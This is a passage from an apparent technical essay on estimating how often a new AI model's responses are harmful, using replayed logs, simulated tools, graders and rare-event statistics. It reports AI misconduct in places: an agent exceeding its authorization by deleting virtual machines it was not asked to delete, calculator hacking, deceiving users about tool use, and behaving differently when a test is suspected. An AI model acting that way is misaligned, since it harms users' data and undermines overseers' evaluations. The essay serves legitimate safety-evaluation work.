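| Sampling pipeline | The candidate gets less time to reason than it will have in service | Either direction |

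OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that, as a coding agent, the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does. The effect can be stronger when the system prompt stresses persistence. A replay with a neutral prompt could therefore underestimate the harm rate among users who tell their agents to keep going.

Williams and colleagues have since fixed the sampling pipeline that they think caused most of the environment error in their ChatGPT forecasts. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in a later replay of GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is reassuring only if the new pipeline can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it, since the old one missed most of GPT-5.4's cases. The live setting also keeps changing, and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that drift in its internal processing is one reason its replay estimates are imperfect.

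An unrealistic setting can bias the estimated rate in either direction. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* studied automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the tools while another responds. Making the auditor's moves more realistic raised the scores for concerning behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic audits no longer contained the situations that triggered it. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work. The more realistic audits changed the requests as well as the setting, so the setting alone may not explain these differences, but a single correction factor for an unrealistic setting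 would probably be wrong for some models.

### Why agents are harder to replay

A chat assistant may need one or two searches to answer a message, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Many of those calls read or change things outside the conversation, such as files, servers and databases. These have changed by the time of the replay, and restoring them all exactly is often infeasible.

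Giving the candidate live tools is dangerous because the model could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to forecast. In one incident during OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and removed working copies of code, possibly including unsaved work. The same actions in a replay with live tools would have damaged real machines.

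### A second model plays the tools

Williams and colleagues avoid live systems by having another language model, the tool simulator, write the result of each tool call. They give the simulator the original trajectory (everything the old agent did and saw in that turn), the codebase as it stood at the time, a searchable store of tool calls and responses from other conversations, and read-only access to network services.

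An invented task shows how these can work together. A user asks an agent to find out why a nightly report has failed, and the old agent read the error log, restarted the job and checked that it was running. In the replay, the candidate might take these steps:

1. It asks for the error log. The old agent made the same call, so the simulator returns the recorded result.
2. It edits a file and runs the tests. The simulator runs them on the old codebase in a container, an isolated environment where they can't affect anything else, and returns the real output.
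3. It looks up the report in a ticketing system that the old agent never used. The simulator checks the store to see what such responses look like, and reads the ticket through the read-only connection.
4. It deletes last month's reports from cloud storage. The simulator writes a plausible confirmation, and the real reports stay where they are.

The grader can then label the deletion as harmful, although nobody has lost any data.

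The original trajectory also helps the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a brief service outage. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. If every tool worked perfectly in the replay, the candidate would have fewer obstacles to work around, and the estimated harm rate could be too low.

The tool results in the trajectory reflect changes the old agent had already made. If the old agent restarted the nightly job and the candidate checks it without restarting it, the recorded answer, "running", is wrong. The simulator has to determine which old results still apply, and this gets harder as the candidate's actions diverge from the old agent's. The simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable where the two models behave most differently.

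A simulated tool can fail just because it lacks a record, such as a user's ID, that existed in the real system. To test its simulated tools fairly, *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal apps, infers from each real trace the state that must have existed before the call and loads that state into the simulator.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) also notes that a simulated tool may return different results for the same call in the same state. It suggests storing earlier calls and responses so that the simulator can check them before answering a similar call. Inconsistent results are a problem when an evaluator compares two models on the same prefix. If the candidate's simulated folder contains a password file and the old model's does not, a difference in their behavior may come from the simulator.

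OpenAI makes such comparisons before release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with grader errors, simulator faults that affect both models would distort this ratio less than the absolute rates.

### What a 50% win rate means

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on their sample of about 120,000 employee coding sessions, drawn uniformly from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code. The results therefore may not hold for sessions whose code they could not restore.

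GPT-5.4 produced the original runs. GPT-5.5 took over at the final turn, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, then read the shared prefix and both versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that Williams and colleagues tested on its own also seemed to help, and the benefits appeared to add up.

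This is good evidence that the aids removed the obvious signs of simulation, but it does not prove that the simulated tools behaved like the real ones. The result depends on the discriminator. Williams and colleagues improved the simulator's and discriminator's prompts in alternation over eight rounds, so the simulator was tuned against that particular discriminator. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's replays, with the same kinds of aids, the judge took the simulated run for the real one only 42% of the time. The candidate had also changed, so a better judge may not explain the whole drop.

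An average win rate near 50% can also hide large faults. If the discriminator always identified the simulation in half of the pairs and always mistook it for the real run in the other half, the win rate would be exactly 50%.

This is a serious weakness for estimating harm rates because harmful actions are rare. A simulator could be perfect in 99% of sessions and obviously fake in the remaining 1%, where the agent runs into a security restriction. Its expected win rate would be $0.99 \times 50\% + 0.01 \times 0\% = 49.5\%$, the same as OpenAI's result. Yet most of the severe misbehavior might occur in that 1%. An evaluator could check for this by reporting win rates separately for sessions with permission errors, network failures or attempts to delete something.

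The real run also came from a different model (GPT-5.4) than the simulated one (GPT-5.5), so the discriminator might favor one model's style regardless of the tools. Using the same model for both runs would isolate the effect of the simulator. OpenAI also tried same-model replay for GPT-5.4, which compares misbehavior rates directly and is therefore more relevant to the forecast.

If the simulator and judge are related models, they may make the same mistake about what a tool would return. *EnvSimBench* (2026) avoids this circular validation by comparing a simulator's predictions with results that a program has verified. An evaluator could do the same for any command that runs in the container, but not for a cloud service whose old state is gone.

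Simulators with less recorded material do worse. In *Improving Evaluation Realism*, the model under test chose between recreations of 50 coding sessions and the originals. Even with the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the recreation less than 20% of the time. The judges and tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the gap between 20% and 49.5% only roughly indicates how much the recorded data helps.

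### Mocked tools at a bank

A company can also test an agent without replaying logged conversations, but it still has to supply the results of the agent's tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents that deal with bank cards. A simulator called Snowglobe, made by a company that employs two of the study's authors, supplies both the synthetic customers and the tool results.

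Nubank mocks every tool that can change something, so the agent gets an invented response in the right format and the bank's systems receive nothing. Read-only tools, such as help-page search, can stay live. Snowglobe gives each synthetic customer some starting data and rules for how that data may change, instead of keeping a database of accounts. The rules keep a card's status the same between two queries unless the agent has done something in between.

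Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 conversations simulated with Snowglobe to 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent. They ranked the versions by their average failure rate on five automatic checks, such as whether the agent had looked up the delivery data. The simulated ranking had the best and worst versions right but swapped the two in the middle. With a simpler simulator that lacked Snowglobe's planning and consistency rules, the best version came last. The estimated rates were less reliable than the ranking. The worst version had an average failure rate of 55.6% in simulation and 43.7% in production. Four versions are too few to estimate how often the ranking would be right.

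The study could not test how the bank's own systems behave, how long they take to respond, what persists in them after a conversation, or what side effects a tool call has. Some harms depend on these things. For instance, an agent might order a replacement card, get no reply from a slow server, and order another. This error would not show up with a mock that answers instantly. Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulation only to choose which versions to test in a live trial, so it doesn't have to reproduce production rates.

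### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

Models readily recognize traditional tests, so an evaluator also needs to know whether they recognize a replay. OpenAI notes on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the replay would underestimate the harm rate.

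Williams and colleagues looked for this by replaying GPT-5.2 on the beginnings of its own ChatGPT conversations. A separate GPT-5.2 call, with no memory of the conversation, classified each full transcript as real use or an evaluation. They ran the same detector on production conversations and traditional evaluations, and used other monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness.

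| Share of transcripts | Production | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how someone might oversee or score the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replay was much closer to production than to traditional evaluations on the first and third measures. On the second, capability tests, such as math problems, also scored zero, but alignment tests scored far higher than replay or production. Replay rates were slightly lower than production rates throughout. With samples of over 200,000, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the replay differed from production in some way, but it did not make the model more suspicious.

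The detector is a model, and its verdict does not record what the answering model believed. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its false alarms in production involved users casually testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replay and production contain the same kinds of real user messages, so this detector would probably treat them alike even if the replayed answers had subtle flaws.

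*Improving Evaluation Realism* suggests that asking a model directly probably gives close to an upper bound on its awareness, while counting only what it mentions unprompted gives a lower bound. But the upper bound applies only to the model tested, and a more capable candidate might notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed. GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations that contained its own earlier replies. In a real forecast, the candidate continues from another model's replies, and the change in style could be a clue.

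## From graded responses to a harm rate

Once the candidate has answered the prefixes, a grader labels each answer and the evaluator counts the harmful ones. That count can be misleading when the harm is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 2,000 produces 50 false alarms per 100,000, which is more than the true rate of many harms. Chance also has a large effect when the result depends on a few cases.

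### Fixing the category before counting

A harm category needs a written definition that covers borderline cases. For unsafe medication advice, for example, the evaluator has to decide whether a correct dose with no warning about alcohol counts. The definition then goes into the grader's instructions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes a grading prompt for toxic online comments that describes what counts as toxic, gives examples, and requires a single digit as the answer, 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

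Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the grader and froze one grader prompt per category before estimating any rates. Freezing matters because a new grader can change the rate even when the model stays the same. OpenAI, for example, had to recompute GPT-5's scores on its Challenging Prompts after its graders changed. Freezing the prompt also prevents an evaluator from adjusting it after release, even unintentionally, until the forecast looks right.

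To measure the grader's accuracy, people label a sample of responses without seeing the grader's labels or the model's name. The grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) validated a model that judges whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968.

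A sample of that size is far too small for a rare harm, because even a perfect score on 94 harmless responses could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, or 3,000 per 100,000. A random sample of replayed responses contains too few harmful ones to measure sensitivity. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a sample of 2,000 responses will contain 0.4 harmful ones on average. Evaluators therefore have to add harmful examples from elsewhere. If those examples are more blatant than the ones in the replay, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

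### How grader errors change the rate

If $r$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the expected share of flagged responses is

$$r_{\text{obs}} = Se \cdot r + (1 - Sp)(1 - r).$$

The first term counts correctly flagged harmful responses, and the second counts false alarms. Take an invented grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995, which would be excellent for most purposes. It grades two models, one of which is twice as harmful as the other (all figures are per 100,000 responses):

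| True rate | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| 20 | 18 | 50 | 68 |

The observed ratio is only 1.15, although the true ratio is 2, because false alarms add about the same amount to both rates and so pull the ratio toward 1. In the earlier example, by contrast, the grader missed half of each model's unsafe answers, which left the ratio unchanged. The observed difference here is 9, close to the true difference of 10, so differences are safer to report than ratios when false alarms are common.

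A low observed rate limits how many false alarms there can be. Williams and colleagues measured self-harm violations in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses after release. A grader with a specificity of 0.9995 would have wrongly flagged about 50, so theirs must have been far more specific on that traffic. But we can't tell from the rate alone how many of the 3.7 were real violations.

### Correcting the rate

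Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests:

$$\hat r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

For the safer model above, this is (59 − 50)/0.8995, which recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. But the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and a small error in specificity can make the result badly wrong. Suppose people check the grader on 10,000 harmless responses. It should wrongly flag about five, but by chance it could easily flag three or seven. With three, the estimated specificity is 0.9997 and the corrected rate is 32 per 100,000. With seven, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, which is reasonable for a formula, but a zero obtained this way isn't evidence that the model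 is safe.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It also gives an adaptive method for dividing human labels between estimates of the two error rates, which narrows the interval. For a rare harm, nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses. In the invented case, a hundred harmful examples would be enough to estimate sensitivity, because an error in that estimate changes a rate of 10 by only a small fraction.

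No correction can help if the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated checks on agents that handle transactions and found that the grader recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, so there was no count to correct. In other cases, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. That range is only a rough illustration, because the formula needs sensitivity per turn and the study measured it per pattern.

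The correction also fails when the grader is barely better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the grader is more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one. The denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected estimate, because the variance grows as 1/J². This works well for common outcomes, such as the benchmark accuracy Fiedler studied, but a high J is not enough for rare harms. The invented grader has a J of 0.8995, and its corrected rate could still be 32 or zero.

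Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's harm rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People and the grader both label a random sample of responses, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its harm rate on the remaining responses. A refinement called PPI++ weights the grader's labels by how informative they are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

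Their formulas make it possible to see how each method would do on a rare harm. Suppose the invented grader labels 100,000 responses, people and the grader both label another 2,000 at random, and the true rate is 10 per 100,000:

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 59 | 8 |
| Human labels alone | 10 | 22 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10 | 57 |
| PPI | 10 | 51 |
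| PPI++ | 10 | 21 |

PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen here, but both are less precise than using the human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add more noise than its detections remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader little weight, so it barely improves on the human labels alone. None of these methods has a standard error small enough to measure a rate of 10.

For rare harms, having people read every flagged response works better, if privacy rules allow it. The 100,000 responses produce about 59 flags. Removing the 50 false alarms leaves 9, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 harmful responses, with a standard error of about 3. This takes 59 human labels instead of 2,000. The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among almost 100,000 unflagged responses. If the grader catches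 only 45% of harmful responses, the true rate is 20 per 100,000.

### Graders that favor one model

A grader may also be more accurate for one model than for another. Suppose both models have a true rate of 10 per 100,000, but the candidate writes longer answers with more medical detail. This leads the grader to flag 70 of every 100,000 harmless responses instead of 50. The observed rates are 79 for the candidate and 59 for the other model, so the candidate looks a third more harmful.

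Correcting both rates with figures measured on the old model makes this worse. The old model's corrected rate is 10 and the candidate's is 32, so the false difference grows from a third to threefold. Fiedler found the same kind of failure in simulations. When the gap in J between two models reached 0.3, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration had more bias than no correction, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

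Gaps this large occur in practice. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B grade answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. J was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In Fiedler's case study, shared calibration could produce a confident result that favored the wrong model. Labeling a calibration sample from each model remedies this but doubles the labeling work.

Correcting the two arms of a comparison separately often leaves a very wide interval for the difference between them. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for one comparison and got an interval from −0.146 to +0.197. In another of its comparisons, changing seven of 600 labels eliminated the difference.

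Some graders also read the candidate's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues did this for misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about tool use, because the intent may not be visible in the answer. A candidate that reasons less openly than the old model could then seem safer because the grader misses more. When they hid the reasoning in replayed WildChat conversations, the mean error of the forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The test did not cover misleading reasoning.

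### Intervals for a handful of cases

Even with a perfect grader, a rate based on few cases is uncertain. For a replay of 200,000 unrelated prefixes, exact 95% intervals are:

| Harmful responses | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 10.1 to 21.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 40.7 to 60.8 |

The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works well for 100 cases but gives a negative lower limit for three. The intervals should be wider if many prefixes come from the same conversations.

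If the grader finds no harmful responses in the replay, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the harm rate $r$. The chance of finding none in $N$ responses is $(1-r)^N$, or roughly $e^{-Nr}$. This falls to 5% when $Nr$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is about $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200,000 responses, the limit is 1.5 per 100,000. If the grader catches only a fifth of harmful responses, the limit rises to 7.5 per 100,000.

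Zeros cause another problem when an evaluator compares forecasts as ratios or on a log scale. Williams and colleagues therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces $K/N$ with

$$\frac{K + \tfrac12}{N + 1}.$$

This smoothing is equivalent to adding one imaginary response that is half harmful. It gives the average of the plausible rates after updating a particular neutral assumption, the Jeffreys prior, on the data. With zero harmful cases in 200,000 responses, the estimated rate becomes 0.25 per 100,000, while with 100 cases it hardly changes. The smoothed figure is still a point estimate, and for zero cases it depends entirely on the prior and the sample size.

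An interval for a corrected rate also has to include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity in each round of a cluster bootstrap like the one described earlier. But if the grader made no errors in the calibration sample, every round treats it as perfect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* avoids this by drawing the grader's error rates from distributions based on the Jeffreys prior, which allow for errors that did not appear in the sample.

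### How rare a new harm can be before an audit misses it

The intervals above apply to harms that already have a grader. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI also registered a forecast about harms that nobody had listed, namely that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur above a certain rate in ChatGPT traffic. To make this testable, Williams and colleagues had to work out how common a new behavior must be for an audit to find it almost certainly. The threshold is about 2.86 per 100,000 responses, and it follows from four steps:

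1. They assumed that the audit finds any new type of behavior that appears at least 10 times in the sample. A type can therefore escape only if it appears 9 times or fewer.
2. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold.
3. They assumed at most 10 new types. Dividing the 5% among them leaves a 0.5% chance of missing each one, which keeps the total at 5% or less.
4. They looked for the smallest rate $\theta$ at which a sample of $N \approx 700{,}000$ responses would contain 9 or fewer cases with a probability of at most 0.5%:

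$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{0.05}{10}.$$

For rare events, the number of cases closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\theta$. This mean must be about 20 for the chance of getting at least 10 cases to reach 99.5%. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The threshold depends most on the first assumption. If one case were enough for the audit to detect a new behavior, the mean would need to be only 5.3 and the threshold would fall to 0.76 per 100,000. If the audit missed half of the cases, the threshold would double to 5.7. The only evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which it would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

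The 700,000 responses came from real traffic after release. A replay of 200,000 prefixes has a threshold of 10 per 100,000 by the same standard. OpenAI gave a looser limit when it said that its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior that rare would appear once on average in such a replay, and about 37% of replays would contain no cases.

### More prefixes or more responses per prefix

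An evaluator who can afford more computation can replay more prefixes or have the candidate answer each prefix several times. With $N$ prefixes and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the replay rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{r(1-r) - \sigma^2}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $q_X(h)$, the candidate's probability of a harmful response, across prefixes. Extra responses shrink only the second term. If the total number of responses $M = Nk$ is fixed, this becomes

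$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(1-r) + (k-1)\,\sigma^2}{M},$$

which is smallest when $k = 1$. One response per prefix is therefore best whenever new prefixes cost nothing extra.

For a fixed number of responses, sampling several per prefix instead of one loses more precision when the risk is concentrated in fewer prefixes. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the evaluator can sample 100,000 responses. One response to each of 100,000 prefixes gives a standard error of 4.5 per 100,000. If 1% of prefixes each carry a 2% risk and the rest carry none, ten responses to each of 10,000 prefixes raise the standard error only to 4.9. But if 0.04% of prefixes each carry a 50% risk and the rest carry none, it rises to 10.5, because a sample of 10,000 prefixes contains only about four of the dangerous ones.

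Repeating makes more sense for coding agents, where rebuilding the files and tools for a session can cost much more than running the candidate again. If each new prefix costs $c$ times as much as one response, the best number of responses per prefix is

$$k^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{r(1-r)-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

With $c = 20$, this is about 31 in the first case and 4 or 5 in the second.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how risk is distributed across requests. It tested five small models on 313 openly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but to 74% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled at random. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Many requests whose most likely answer was harmless therefore still carried a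 small risk of a harmful one.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million on one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% on a paraphrase of it. This favors using many different prefixes, since a thousand answers to the first wording would not reveal the risk of the second. These were all harmful requests, though, and the results may differ for ordinary traffic.

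### Oversampling risky prefixes

Most prefixes in a log have almost no chance of producing a particular harm. An evaluator can save computation by choosing risky prefixes more often and then giving each one a smaller weight. If prefix $i$ has a known probability $a_i$ of entering the sample $S$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the candidate's response is harmful, the estimated rate over a log of $L$ prefixes is

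$$\hat r = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{a_i}.$$

Suppose a log has 1,000,000 prefixes and a lightweight classifier marks 20,000 of them as risky. The candidate responds harmfully to 500 per 100,000 of the risky prefixes and 1 per 100,000 of the others, so the overall rate is about 11 per 100,000. The evaluator can sample 40,000 responses and uses all the risky prefixes plus a random 20,000 of the other 980,000. Each risky prefix has a weight of 1, and each of the other sampled prefixes has a weight of 49.

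If the replay finds 100 harmful responses to risky prefixes and one to an ordinary prefix, the estimate is (100 + 49)/1,000,000, or 14.9 per 100,000. Without weights, it would be 101/40,000, or about 250 per 100,000. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.4 per 100,000, compared with 5.2 for a uniform sample of the same size. A uniform sample would need about 190,000 prefixes to reach the same standard error, so using the classifier reduces the number of prefixes to replay by nearly four fifths.

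The estimate can leave out harm that the classifier misses. In about 82% of such samples, no ordinary prefix gets a harmful response, so the estimate rests on the risky group alone. By the rule of three, zero cases in 20,000 ordinary prefixes are compatible with a rate of up to 15 per 100,000 in that group, so the overall rate could still be as high as 25 per 100,000. An evaluator who reported only the risky group's contribution of 10 per 100,000 would hide this uncertainty.

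Reweighting works only if every eligible prefix has some chance of selection. The evaluator may then oversample prefixes on which the old model failed. Replaying only those prefixes biases the comparison, as the earlier example of regression to the mean showed, but if the rest of the log is also sampled, the weights remove the bias.

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes a related tool called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. To estimate a harm rate, the evaluator must find harmful cases efficiently and also know how likely each prefix was to be selected.

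### Methods for very rare harms

The same idea applies to the candidate's responses. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and create an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. For instance, if the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer 2% of the time and the original writes it 0.02% of the time, that answer gets a weight of 0.01. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

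Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extrapolate the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to separate requests that the model sometimes obeys from requests that it never obeyed in 100,000 tries. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the estimated rates.

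Neither saving applies directly to replay, because both methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. They can replace extra responses per prefix, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling the prefixes. They are most useful once an evaluator has a short list of worrying prefixes. Both also need access to the model's internals or output probabilities, which outside auditors often lack.

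Other methods search over prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs make a model fail, samples more of them, and reweights the results. For models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million responses to be that precise. The tests used benchmark tasks that models almost always get right, and conversations in a log are harder to search this way.

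*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The method selects the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and a fifth of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment.

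In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query, they measure the probability that the model shows the unwanted behavior. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method estimates this maximum rather than the average harm rate, but the maximum may matter more when a single success would be catastrophic, such as obtaining instructions for making a chemical weapon.

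The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that replaying even a well-designed weighted sample would miss harms from new abilities if the old prefixes give the candidate no occasion to use them.

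## What the log cannot show after the new response

All these methods estimate how often the candidate's next response is harmful. Some harms take several exchanges to develop, and the log can't show how they would develop under X, because the user's next message is a reply to Y, as the woman's thank-you was in the sleeping-pill example.

An evaluator can deal with this in three ways:

| Approach | What follows X's first response | Main weakness |
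|---|---|---|
| Stop after one response | Nothing | Misses harm that develops over several turns |
| Keep the logged user messages | What the user wrote to Y | The messages may not fit what X wrote |
| Simulate the user | Messages from a second language model | The simulated person may not react as the real one would |

Suppose the evaluator wants the rate of harm in X's second response. If $a$ is X's first response to prefix $h$, and $u$ is the user's reply, this rate is

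$$r_2(X) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim X(\cdot \mid h)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim P(\cdot \mid h,a)}\big[q_X(h,a,u)\big],$$

where $q_X(h,a,u)$ is the probability that the second response is harmful. The evaluator can compute everything except $P(u \mid h,a)$, the way real people reply to X. Keeping the logged messages replaces it with the way people replied to Y, and simulation replaces it with a language model's guess.

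Logged messages are good enough when they depend little on the previous answer. Someone translating a letter one paragraph at a time will probably send the second paragraph however X translates the first. But if X asks about other medicines and the woman's logged reply thanks it for its advice, X may respond as if it had already approved the dose, or as if she were ignoring its question. Neither situation would arise in real use, and X could also take the mismatch as a sign that it is being tested.

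### Harm that builds up over several turns

Williams and colleagues stop after one response. They report that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The result is plausible for most of their categories, because uniform sampling already includes messages from late in long chats, and a model that writes hateful content usually does so in direct answer to a request. But it could also mean that the simulated users were too unrealistic to help.

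The test is least informative about harms that arise because the model's replies change the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users mention a mildly paranoid belief, such as that a neighbor is watching them. Y agrees with 20 of them, and half of those go on to say something more extreme. X agrees with 200, and half of those also go further. Both models respond harmfully to 40% of the more extreme messages. In real use, X would receive 100 of these messages and respond harmfully to 40. Y's log contains only ten, so the replay finds four harmful responses. The replay does show that X agrees with the milder belief ten times as often as Y, which is a useful warning, but it can't show how many users would then go further.

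Emotional dependence is even harder to detect, because each reply may be harmless by itself. A person who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening and stops seeing friends may never receive a response that a grader would flag. Simulating two or three more turns would not help much, since the dependence develops over weeks and many conversations.

Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 10.6 harmful responses per 100,000 in the emotional reliance category, close to GPT-5.2's production rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The forecast rests on roughly 21 cases from about 200,000 prefixes, so chance is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Williams and colleagues do not isolate the cause. Possible causes include the model's effect on its users and a fault in the replay environment.

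The same-model replay puts an upper limit on some of these effects. Its prefixes contained GPT-5.4's own earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. If those reactions made harmful responses more common later in the chats, the increase would count as prefix shift. Prefix shift could have changed rates by at most 2.5×, which is too little to explain the whole miss for emotional reliance. But this limit applies only to rates per response.

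### Simulated users who change with the model

A simulated user can reply to what X actually wrote, but the simulation introduces a new kind of confounding. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call it user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a study mostly from Google DeepMind. A language model playing a person fills gaps in the description with whatever makes the conversation coherent, so the simulated person can change depending on the response. In their hypothetical example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. He may become a serious athlete if the coach uses technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. If he then reports being happier with the second coach, the reason may only be that the less active man is easier to please.

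The same could happen in a replay about painkillers. Model X asks whether the user takes a blood thinner, and the simulated user says yes, perhaps because the question makes that answer more likely. Model Y doesn't ask, and its simulated user doesn't take one. Whether a real person takes the drug would be settled before either model answered.

Let $m$ be the model in the conversation, $s$ the user's stated traits and $v$ the unstated ones. A simulation then gives

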